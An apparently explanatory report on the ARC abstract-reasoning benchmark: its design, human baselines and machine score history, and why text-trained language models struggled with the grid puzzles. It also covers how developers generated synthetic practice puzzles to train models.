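# How language models came to solve abstract grid puzzles: synthetic training, test-time computation and their cost

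## The puzzles, the contest and the claim to be examined

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a family of visual puzzles that researchers use to test artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first collection in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. People can usually do this without practice, but for years language models, the systems behind chatbots, could not. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% when researchers simply showed it the puzzles. By November 2026, the best model was solving more than 95% of the hidden puzzles in both collections that use this format, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

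People often attribute the rise in scores to developers training models on huge numbers of artificial practice puzzles. If they are right, the scores may be poor evidence that a model can learn something new from a few examples. To judge that explanation, readers need to know something about what the test requires, who has seen it and what counts as preparation.

### A task, and a small example

In ARC, each puzzle is called a task, and each worked example is called a demonstration pair, which consists of an input grid and its correct output grid. A typical task has two to five demonstration pairs, followed by one or more test inputs whose outputs the solver can't see. A grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver isn't told the rule that turns inputs into outputs or the size of the output grid, so it has to choose the height and width as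 well as the colour of every cell.

The toy task below is smaller than most real ones, whose median grid in the 2019 collection measured 9 cells by 10. Digits stand for colours, with 0 for the black background. A language model working from text receives a grid in roughly the same form.

```
          Pair 1     Pair 2     Pair 3     Test

Input     0 0 0 0    0 0 0 6    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
          0 3 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 8 0
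          0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    2 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0

Output    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 6    0 0 0 0
          0 3 0 0    0 0 0 6    0 0 0 0       ?
          0 3 0 0    0 0 0 6    2 0 0 0
          0 3 0 0    0 0 0 6    2 0 0 0
```

The rule is that the coloured cell fills the column below it, down to the bottom edge. The correct test output is therefore:

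```
0 0 0 0
0 0 8 0
0 0 8 0
0 0 8 0
```

This report calls this the column-fill task. It is easy, but it shows why a task needs several pairs. Pair 2 alone fits two rules, "fill everything below the cell" and "fill the cell's whole column", because its cell is in the top row. Pairs 1 and 3 rule out the whole-column rule. The test input also has a colour and a column that appear in no demonstration, so a solver that copied the most similar output would fail.

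Scoring is strict, so a solver that filled the whole column in the test would get fifteen of the sixteen cells right and receive no credit. The rules on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page require exactly two predicted grids per test input, and at least one must match the answer in every cell. Chollet originally allowed three tries and gave credit for a task only if the solver got every test output in it right. Contest scoring now gives partial credit. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a task with two test inputs earns half credit for one correct output, and the final score is the average over tasks.

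### What Chollet wanted to measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to comparing AI systems by their skill at fixed tasks such as board games. A developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can bring a system to almost any level of skill at such a task, so that skill is little guide to how the system would cope with something unfamiliar. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and defined this efficiency formally.

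For the benchmark, this meant that neither the system nor its developer should know the evaluation tasks in advance. Most ARC tasks do not come from a program, because a developer could reverse-engineer it and solve every task it produced. Chollet also wanted a benchmark to avoid tasks that anyone can produce in unlimited numbers. Developers later produced ARC-like tasks in very large numbers, so the practice in dispute is one the design was supposed to prevent. Chollet had called his hopes for ARC highly speculative and acknowledged that the test might have shortcuts he had not foreseen.

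Every test presupposes some knowledge, and Chollet listed what ARC presupposes. He took the list from developmental psychology, where it goes by the name of Core Knowledge:

- Objects hold together and persist, even behind other objects.
- Some processes look as if they aim at a goal.
- One can count, compare and sort small quantities, up to about ten.
- Shapes have elementary geometry: symmetry, rotation, straight lines, inside and outside.

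Children typically have all this before age four. ARC requires no language or facts about the world. The column-fill task needs only the ideas of a distinct object, "below" and an edge.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists weaknesses in the 2019 collection, now called ARC-AGI-1. Together, the entries to a 2020 contest had solved 49% of its private tasks, mostly by brute-force program search, trying very many combinations of simple grid operations until one fits the demonstrations. The organisers had also used the same 100 private tasks in four contests. The paper estimates that they had sent entrants about 10,000 scores on those tasks, and each score gave a small clue to what the tasks contained.

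ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format. Its designers removed the evaluation tasks that the 2020 entries had solved and made the new tasks larger and more intricate. A task may combine several rules, some steps may depend on the results of earlier ones, and how a rule applies may depend on the surroundings. Some tasks define a symbol inside the grid and then use it. For example, a column-fill task might fill downward from cells of some colours and upward from others, with a small key in the corner showing the direction for each colour. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, instead consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

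### Hidden tasks and the offline contest

A published puzzle is a weak test of a model trained on much of the web, since the answer may be in the training data. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation in 2024. It now runs the benchmark and keeps some tasks unpublished for this reason.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone |
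| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | The foundation, and companies whose models it tests |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | The foundation and a few trusted parties |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their makers' servers, so testing them means sending the tasks there. ARC Prize requires those companies to agree not to retain any data, but acknowledges that some tasks could still leak over time. In these tests, a model receives the task and returns a grid, and by default it cannot run code or search the web.

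In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks are easier than the hidden ones, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers made scores more comparable by sorting tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the three evaluation sets.

The private set belongs to an annual contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants submit software that runs without internet access, so it cannot call a commercial model. For ARC-AGI-2, the software gets four Nvidia L4 graphics processors, with 24 GB of memory each, and at most twelve hours. One run covers the 240 hidden tasks in the semi-private and private sets, which leaves three minutes per task. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Qwen3.8-27B, a freely downloadable model, can write about 62,000 tokens (the word fragments and digits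 that models read and write) per test input in that time. That is enough for one long attempt but not for a second of the same length.

These limits apply to the run. They place no cap on how long an entrant trains a model beforehand.

Kaggle's live ranking is called the "public leaderboard", but it shows scores on the semi-private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page. Scores on the private set decide the final places. The target has been 85% throughout.

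### How well people do

Published human scores come from very different groups. Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private tasks got the highest scores, 97% and 98%. Chollet and colleagues do not describe how they chose these two people, and elsewhere they associate scores above 97% with people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution. The two scores therefore reflect able solvers and are a poor guide to average human performance.

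In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) measured average human performance on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon's crowd-work site, Mechanical Turk, and gave most of them five tasks each. With three attempts per task, average accuracy was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the number machines now get, it was 60.2% on the evaluation tasks. About a quarter of the people in the evaluation group dropped out before finishing, so the researchers put the three-attempt figure for those tasks between 55.9% and 68.9%. For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one person found the solution.

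For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested 407 members of the public in person. It reports that people can solve 100% of the evaluation tasks, meaning that at least two people solved each task, not that any one person solved them all. Across all the candidate material, Chollet and colleagues count 62% of attempts as successful, where an attempt is any look at a task lasting more than five seconds. After selection, they report success on 66% of attempted test pairs, or 75% when averaged by task. Selection raises these figures because a task was included only if at least two people had solved it.

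The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues for a lower figure on the semi-private set, about 53% at most. It takes the average number of people who solved each task, 4.8 according to a chart, and divides it by the nine or ten who, by the foundation's account, usually tried. That divisor is uncertain, because Chollet and colleagues say only that between two and ten people attempted each task, and fewer attempts would mean a higher success rate. Average human accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 is probably between half and three quarters.

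The post also raises the possibility that some tasks have several defensible answers, so that people failed by bad luck. Machines later scored above 90%, so this is unlikely to be the main reason people failed, unless the machines have learned which answer the designers tend to prefer.

Estimates of how long people take to solve the puzzles also vary. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) estimates in *ARC-AGI-3* that a person takes about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 task. The crowd workers took more than six minutes per attempt on the evaluation tasks, including the time to draw the answer.

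### Top scores, 2020 to 2026

Machine scores come from the offline contest, which uses private tasks and modest hardware, and from tests of commercial models on semi-private tasks. Annual reports by Chollet, Knoop and Kamradt cover the contest up to 2025; the second is *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of December 2026. For commercial models, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives scores for late 2025, and the foundation's list covers 2026.

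| Date | System | Hidden set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | Private | 20% | – | Chollet and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024* |
| End of 2023 | MindsAI | Private | 33% | – | Chollet and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024* |
| Nov 2024 | MindsAI | Private | 55.5% | – | Chollet and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024* |
| Dec 2024 | OpenAI o3, preview | Semi-private | 88% | – | Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2* |
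| May 2025 | OpenAI o3, public version | Semi-private | 53% | 3% | Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2* |
| Nov 2025 | NVARC | Private | – | 24.03% | Chollet and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025* |
| Dec 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro | Semi-private | 90.5% | 54.2% | *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | Semi-private | 97.5% | 92.5% | ARC Prize |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 98.5% | 95.8% | ARC Prize |
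| Dec 2026 | Fields Model | Private | – | 91.25% | Faisal |

Machines' scores fell almost to zero on the new collection of puzzles in the spring of 2025. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% on it as noise. Eighteen months later, machines had nearly solved the collection. In the 2026 contest, four teams scored above 85%, all with systems running offline.

### Four kinds of computation, and the claim

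A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them. The work behind an ARC answer can happen at four stages, which people often fail to distinguish when they argue about the scores.

In ordinary pretraining, which comes first, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly prose and computer code. Synthetic-task training usually follows, in which the developer trains the model further on practice puzzles produced by a program or another language model. For the column-fill task, these might include thousands of puzzles in which coloured cells fall, spread or extend lines in various directions, and perhaps column-fill itself. Both stages end before the model is tested.

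Test-time training begins only when the test tasks arrive. The system adjusts the model's weights using the demonstration pairs from those tasks, in this example the three pairs above and altered copies of them. The last stage is inference, in which the model produces its answer with the weights fixed. It may write out the grid at once, reason for many pages first, or write a program and run it.

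People often say "synthetic pretraining" when they mean synthetic-task training. *ARC Prize 2024*, for example, describes the MindsAI model as "pretrained" on ARC tasks and synthetic data, although the team started with an existing language model. This usage suggests a model trained only on puzzles, which is much rarer.

Outsiders can't easily see the boundary with commercial models, because companies do not publish everything they train on. *ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation believes the newest reasoning models have been trained on many ARC-like tasks, "either incidentally or intentionally".

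The claim at issue is that language models need synthetic-task training to solve these puzzles, and that the resulting scores do not show efficient learning, because a model that has practised on a dense sample of similar puzzles has bought its skill in Chollet's sense. Either part could be true without the other. A model might do well with no practice puzzles and still be an inefficient learner, because it has read far more text than any person could. Or it might need a lot of practice to get used to grids but then learn each new rule quickly.

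The contest results give mixed evidence on whether specialised puzzle training is necessary. The 2025 winner relied heavily on synthetic tasks and test-time training. A year later, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 87.22% on the public leaderboard, within the contest's limits, using an open general-purpose model mainly to write and test programs. This result seriously weakens the claim that specialised training is indispensable, but it does not clearly refute it. One of Frieder's selected submissions used weights further trained on recorded runs of the system, and the base model's own training may have included similar puzzles.

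## Why models trained on text did badly on the puzzles

The simplest way to test a language model on ARC is to write out the demonstration pairs and the test input as digits and ask for the missing grid. Researchers call this direct prompting. The model is not trained on synthetic tasks, its weights stay fixed, and it produces the answer more or less directly.

Models trained on text scored poorly for years. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 solved 77 of the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, solved 85. GPT-4 solved a similar number, 74, in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), and only 15 of those were from the harder evaluation tasks. ARC Prize tested models from 2024 on the hidden tasks, giving each the same simple prompt. It added GPT-4.5 in March 2025 (ARC Prize,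 2025) and three more models that June (*We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*).

| Date | Model | Public training | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | – | 0% | – | Chollet and colleagues |
| Early 2024 | GPT-4 | 15% | 4% | – | *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | – | 9% | 5% | Chollet and colleagues |
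| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | – | 8% | 4.5% | Chollet and colleagues |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 21% | 14% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Mar 2025 | GPT-4.5 | – | – | 10.3% | ARC Prize |
| Jun 2025 | Grok 3 | – | – | 5.5% | ARC Prize |
| Jun 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | – | – | 4.4% | ARC Prize |
| Jun 2025 | GPT-4.1-Nano | – | – | 0.0% | ARC Prize |

GPT-4.5 had two attempts per test input, while the 2024 models had one. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick all scored 0.0%.

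Five overlapping explanations have some support. The text format may hide the shape of the grid. The scoring may penalize small mistakes. The problems may be unfamiliar. The models may only be able to retrieve stored patterns. Or they may misread the grids but reason well enough from the misreading.

### A grid as a line of text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, so the grid has to become a single line, usually row by row with one token per cell. Horizontal neighbours stay next to each other, but in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one below it end up about 30 tokens apart, or about 60 if a space or comma follows every cell. In the column-fill task, the cells that need filling are therefore scattered through the text, but they form one unbroken run if the puzzle is turned on its side.

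Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, took three types of simple task with clearly horizontal or vertical objects and gave GPT-4 50 tasks of each type in each orientation. They also tried a different encoding, in which a separate program, ARGA, found the objects in each grid and listed their properties. The table shows how many of each 50 tasks GPT-4 solved.

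| Task type | Grid as text, horizontal | Grid as text, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

A model that solves 46 filling tasks but fails 49 of 50 when they are rotated has trouble with the layout. Using the object list removed almost all of the difference between the two orientations.

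Columns are only part of the trouble. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles with a single row, which require no vertical comparison. It solved 33 of 50 tasks that involved moving a block by one cell, but only 12 of 50 that involved moving it by three. When the puzzles were written as lists of objects, it solved 50 and 49. Apparently it also had difficulty counting along a run of identical tokens.

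The better encoding helped much less on real ARC tasks. GPT-4 solved 23 of 50 easy tasks, up from 13, and 97 of all 400 training tasks, up from 81. Even these gains overstate the encoding's benefit. The 50 easy tasks were ones ARGA could already solve, and ARGA divided each grid into objects in the way that best suited its own solution, so the lists included a hint about the answer. Even with that hint, GPT-4 failed three quarters of the training tasks.

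Some early scores were low because of a more trivial problem with formatting. Mirchandani and colleagues noticed that a popular version of ARC had no spaces between the digits, so the software that splits text into tokens could turn "8686" into two tokens of "86", leaving no separate token for each cell. Many language models scored at or near zero on that version.

More recent models are still sensitive to the encoding. *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) tested models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same grids in nine text and image formats. The model placed a green cell one column too far to the right when the digits of each row were run together, but got the position right when there were spaces between them. Adding an image to the text made its output grids more similar to the correct ones. The study used only five puzzles, so the size of the benefit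 is uncertain.

Changing the notation is not always enough. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) tested models on searching grids of letters, and tried removing the spaces, listing every cell by row and column, and asking for more thorough step-by-step reasoning. None of these changes helped significantly. This suggests that Xu and colleagues' object lists worked because a program had already grouped the cells, which is much of the work of solving a puzzle.

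### One wrong cell

A model that infers the correct rule still has to write out the whole grid without an error. If it gets each cell right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all *n* cells right is *pⁿ*.

| Output grid | Cells | 99% accuracy per cell | 99.9% accuracy per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 (column-fill) | 16 | 85% | 98% |
| 9 × 10 | 90 | 40% | 91% |
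| 20 × 20 | 400 | 2% | 67% |
| 30 × 30 | 900 | 0.01% | 41% |

A small improvement in reliability can produce a large increase in the score. On a 400-cell grid, cutting the error rate per cell from one in a hundred to one in a thousand raises a model's success rate from almost zero to two in three.

Real errors cluster in the same grids. A model that skips a row misplaces every row after it, and a model with the wrong rule gets many cells wrong together. Clustering leaves more grids perfect for the same average accuracy, so the table overstates how harsh the scoring is. A solver can also easily get most cells right without understanding the puzzle. In the column-fill task, copying the test input would get 14 of the 16 cells right.

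Some wrong answers were close. In one example from *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, a mid-sized version of Meta's LLaMA got everything right except for a skipped row and one yellow cell. GPT-4 produced a grid of the correct size for 567 of the 800 tasks, but only 74 of those grids also had the correct contents. The correct size is often the same as the input's, so most of the other 493 could be anything from a single slip to a complete failure to find the rule.

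A better test is to keep the rule and vary the size of the grid. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, first sorted the public tasks by the number of cells in their demonstration grids. Models before OpenAI's o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, and most tasks have around 1,000. The crowd workers tested by LeGris and colleagues also found some tasks harder than others, but the difficulty had little to do with size.

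He then doubled every row and column in 39 tasks that o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had solved. Each task's rule stayed about the same, but its grids now had four times as many cells. The model solved 8 of the enlarged tasks.

Exact scoring could account for a drop of this size by itself. The 39 tasks came from 57 that o1-mini had solved in an earlier test, so its chance of repeating a success was about 68%. If all its failures were independent slips in single cells, and the tasks were equally hard, quadrupling the cells would raise that chance to the fourth power, giving 22%, or eight or nine of the 39 tasks. Neither assumption can be quite right, and the close match is probably partly luck. Still, we cannot tell from the experiment whether o1-mini misread the larger grids, lost track of distant cells or just had more chances to slip.

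### Unfamiliar problems

Models trained on text may have done badly on ARC simply because they lacked practice. Books, websites and computer code contain tables, number sequences and pictures made of typed characters, but few problems that look like ARC.

Mirchandani and colleagues found evidence that models learn more from ordinary text than one might expect. They replaced the ten digits in the puzzles with ten tokens picked at random, such as "falls" and "2010". No model could have been trained on the puzzles in that form, yet text-davinci-003 still solved an average of 44 of the 800 tasks, about half of its score with digits. The score may have fallen partly because the model had memorised some of the tasks, which were all on the web, and partly because digits have useful associations that random words lack.

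There is also evidence that training on related tasks helps. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, which describes how the MindsAI team trained its contest models, Cole and Osman (2025) found that training on computer code improved ARC performance more than training on extra language tasks did. They suggest that this is because code requires a model to keep track of details in its context. Outside ARC, *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from teaching models to build layouts from typed characters.

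The most detailed test of practice gave much less encouraging results. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained and evaluated three small models in more than 1,000 runs. Their puzzles came from generators, short programs that each produce many puzzles with the same rule but different colours, positions and sizes. A column-fill generator, for example, would vary the colour and place of the starting cell. Using generators let them separate new puzzles with a practised rule from puzzles with a new rule.

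The best of the three was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights. It scored 54.4% on new puzzles from generators it had trained on, but never more than 3.5% during training on the original ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. The other two models never scored above 2.75%.

Training on more varied puzzles helped somewhat. When the researchers raised the number of puzzle generators from 60 to 193, Qwen3-1.7B's score on a fixed set of 50 practised rules rose from 39.3% to 51.6%, although the total number of training puzzles also tripled. The model still did well on about 50 of 191 rules and scored near zero on many others, even though it had trained on all of them.

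Training on thousands of grid puzzles did not fix the problem for these models, which suggests that unfamiliarity with grids was not the only cause. But the models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one might learn more from the same training. The ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks are also harder than the practice puzzles, as well as new.

### Stored patterns

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. A prompt selects one of them, and the model runs it on the input, a process he calls "memorize, fetch, apply". He argues that a new problem also requires combining stored pieces into a program that did not exist before, and that a fixed network answering directly cannot do this.

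Such a model might be able to solve the column-fill task, since extending a line is a common operation. In the harder version with a colour key in the corner, the model may have learned all the parts of the rule, but it has to combine them while solving the puzzle.

Chollet's main evidence was that scores stayed low as models grew. GPT-4o was far larger than the systems that won the first contest by brute-force search, but it did worse. *Abstract Visual Reasoning Enabled by Language* (2023) is consistent with this. Accuracy on the public training tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the size again. But we would also expect slow growth if larger models were gradually getting better at reading and copying long grids.

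In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues write that no system answering directly with fixed weights scored above 11%. But the same report lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private tasks with direct prompting, so the limit can't apply to every model and set of tasks. They may have meant only contest entries.

The experiments with small models fit Chollet's view better than the early scores do. Accuracy fell from 54.4% on practised rules to 3.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which is about what one would expect from a system that stores and retrieves rules. But Nishat and colleagues also found a large fall when the rules stayed the same and the grids got larger. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells, and its accuracy dropped from 68.5% to 24.3% on larger ones. Accuracy fell less, from 65% to 51.4%, when they trained on large grids and tested on small ones. A failure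 to recombine rules cannot explain these results, because the tests required no new combinations.

Some evidence also suggests that fixed networks can recombine simple operations. Mirchandani and colleagues generated sequence puzzles whose rules chain together steps such as reversing, shifting and swapping. Text-davinci-003 solved 75% of them, and 58% when random symbols replaced the usual ones. These puzzles are much easier than ARC tasks, and the individual steps are common in text. The result counts against the claim that such a model can only retrieve a whole rule and apply it, though I would not call this fluid intelligence.

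### Misreading the grid

The last explanation is that the models could find the rule if they saw the grid correctly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with images in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. In the ordinary condition, a model saw all the pictures in a puzzle and answered. In the other, the same model first described each picture separately, so that it couldn't compare them yet, and then answered with the descriptions added.

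On Mini-ARC, a set of 149 simplified puzzles on 5 by 5 grids, GPT-4o's score rose from 8.05% to 20.13%. Scores on two other sets of visual puzzles rose by 11 and 12.5 percentage points. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to misperception.

That figure probably overstates how much misreading mattered. They assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, so a model that misread a picture and would also have missed the rule counted only as misreading. In their Mini-ARC sample, reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 once the model had the descriptions, so it evidently would have failed some of the misread puzzles even if it had read them correctly. Writing descriptions also gives the model more computation, which could help for reasons unrelated to perception.

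Most published ARC scores come from tests that presented the puzzles as text, and models of this period did even worse with images. On Xu and colleagues' 50 easy tasks, the image version of GPT-4 solved 2 and the text version solved 13. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) also found the image version substantially worse. The problem remained in 2026, when *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* reported that three leading model families located filled cells far less accurately when the cells were plain squares than when they were typed characters.

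Xu and colleagues also used Mini-ARC. GPT-4 solved 35 of the 149 puzzles (23%) from plain text and 45 (30%) with object lists. The descriptions that more than doubled GPT-4o's score therefore only brought it close to what an older model had managed from text. The prompts differed, but much of the gain seems to have come from making up for the difficulty of working from images. Even on tiny grids and with object lists, GPT-4 still failed most of the puzzles.

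Perception may matter more when grids are large. The games of ARC-AGI-3 use screens of 4,096 cells. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a model that could already plan but ran out of moves when it received the screens as raw numbers. With images and computed spatial relations instead, it finished in 6 moves, compared with about 10 for a person.

### Which remedies should work

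The explanations differ in what they imply about remedies.

| If the main cause is | Synthetic-task training | Better encoding alone | Longer reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text format | Helps, through practice at following columns | Enough | Helps if the model works out the objects first |
| Exact scoring | Helps, through more reliable copying | Helps a little | Helps if the model checks its grid or writes a program |
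| Unfamiliar problems | Helps most | Does little | Does little |
| Retrieval of stored patterns | Helps only near the practised rules | Does little | Enough, if the model builds new rules as it reasons |
| Misreading | Helps, through practice at reading grids | Enough | Helps if the model rereads the grid |

Synthetic training should help at least somewhat whichever explanation is correct, so a higher score after such training is only weak evidence for any one of them. It does not show that lack of practice was the models' only problem.

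Better encoding is a more revealing test because it doesn't change the model. It nearly closed the performance gap between horizontal and vertical objects, but GPT-4 solved only 16 more of the 400 tasks in the full training set. Format and misreading were real obstacles for GPT-4, but removing them was far from enough.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did little in *Stuck in the Matrix*, but training a model to do so seems to work better. In ARC Prize's tests of June 2025, Grok 3 Mini, a small reasoning model, scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1, while Grok 3 scored 5.5% at almost the same cost per task. Nishat and colleagues also got better results when they trained their models to write a program instead of a grid. Accuracy on practised rules rose from 44.3% to 52.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 33.7% to 59.0% for a larger Qwen model. A program does not miscopy cells, so at least part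 of the earlier failure may have come from writing out the answer rather than finding the rule.

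## Generating practice puzzles

Training a model to solve ARC tasks requires far more tasks than people have designed by hand. Rotating or recolouring the existing tasks produces more examples, but each one has the same objects in the same arrangement as the original. Developers who want more variety write programs that generate new puzzles.

Such a program can produce new instances of a known rule, or it can produce new rules. For column-fill, a new instance might be a 12 by 20 grid with a green cell near the right edge. A new rule might make the cell fill upward, or fill downward only until it meets an obstacle. Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, calls success on new instances "within-task generalisation" and success on other tasks "across-task generalisation", and considers the second much more relevant to ARC. Each hidden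 task has its own rule, so skill at column-fill alone does little to help a model solve them.

### More examples of known rules

Hodel's collection, re-ARC, supplies new instances. It contains two hand-written programs for each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks.

One of them, the generator, builds an example from scratch. For column-fill, it would pick a height and width of up to 30 cells, a background colour, the number of coloured cells, and a colour and position for each. It would then draw the input and output grids together. Hodel tried to randomise everything that a rule leaves open, even if the original examples never varied it. The original column-fill grids are all 4 by 4 with a black background, for instance, but the rule doesn't require that size or colour. When a rule is easier to run backwards, the generator usually draws the output first and works out the input from it.

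Randomising this much requires decisions that the original puzzle left open. The column-fill demonstrations never show two coloured cells in the same column, so whoever writes the generator must either avoid that case or choose which colour ends up on top.

The other program, the verifier, computes the output from the input alone. An example is valid only if the verifier's output matches the generator's. The verifiers reproduce nearly all the original examples. In six tasks the verifier fails on one original example, and in five others the originals contained errors or Hodel slightly changed the rule. Comparing the two programs' outputs catches coding mistakes, but it can't show that people could solve the example. Since the same person wrote both programs, both could contain the same misreading of the rule.

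Every generator can make at least 10,000 different examples, and most can make far more. Users can adjust the difficulty by narrowing the range of random choices, for example to grids 10 to 30 cells high instead of 1 to 30.

*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to all 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, in a collection called Re-ARC2. A coding agent wrote the generators. The researchers checked the results with programs and by eye, had a model from a different family audit them, and corrected the flagged cases that needed it.

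### Language models that write new rules

However many examples re-ARC produces, they all follow the same 400 rules. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, used a language model to invent more. Their system is called BARC. It starts from programs that people wrote for ARC training tasks, which the researchers call seeds. A seed consists of a description in English, a function that applies the rule, and a function that makes suitable inputs. A seed for column-fill might look like this:

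```python
# The coloured cell fills the column below it, down to the bottom edge.

def transform_grid(grid):
    output = grid.copy()
    row, col = find_coloured_cell(grid)
    output[row:, col] = grid[row, col]
    return output

def generate_input():
    height, width = randint(3, 30), randint(3, 30)
    grid = black_grid(height, width)
    row, col = randint(0, height - 2), randint(0, width - 1)
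    grid[row, col] = randint(1, 9)
    return grid
```

Running the two functions repeatedly gives new instances of column-fill. To get new rules, BARC goes through three stages:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of several seeds and writes a new one that changes or combines their ideas. From column-fill and a puzzle about obstacles, it might write "each coloured cell fills the column below it until it meets a grey bar".
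2. The system finds the seeds whose descriptions are most similar to the new one. It shows them to a language model, which writes the two functions for the new puzzle.
3. The system runs the input function several times and applies the rule to each result, which produces the pairs of a finished task.

The separate input function matters because a good input for one rule is often useless for another. Random coloured cells suit column-fill, but a puzzle about completing a symmetrical pattern needs one that is already nearly symmetrical. The function also means that the language model doesn't have to draw grids itself, which early models did badly.

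The researchers began with 100 seeds and later wrote 60 more for training tasks that were still difficult for their models. They generated 200,000 problems, called ARC-Heavy, from the 160 seeds. They then added their earlier synthetic problems and 100,000 examples from re-ARC to make ARC-Potpourri, a set of 400,000.

NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, also used language models to write puzzles and the code for them. NVIDIA, which employs the two team members, describes a pipeline that generated puzzles in stages, broke them down into concepts and used progressively stronger open models. Such a pipeline might split column-fill into "find the isolated cell" and "extend a line to the edge", then combine the second with a colour key from another puzzle. The contest's time limit was too short for long reasoning, so the team did this work beforehand and trained a small, fast model on the results.

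NVARC published 103,000 synthetic puzzles. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, the team trained its four-billion-weight model on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 31 per puzzle. About 90% of this material was synthetic, and the rest included re-ARC, Mini-ARC and ConceptARC, another small collection of ARC-style puzzles.

BARC and NVARC both mainly checked whether the generated code ran. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* found no report that either team tested whether two generators followed different rules, or whether a task's demonstration pairs determined its rule. A collection of 100,000 puzzles may therefore contain far fewer rules, and some puzzles may have several reasonable answers.

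### A corpus with stricter checks

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* also presents a new corpus designed to avoid both problems. Each rule in it is a short program in a small language made for the purpose. No language model wrote any of the rules, and a search program chose which ones to keep.

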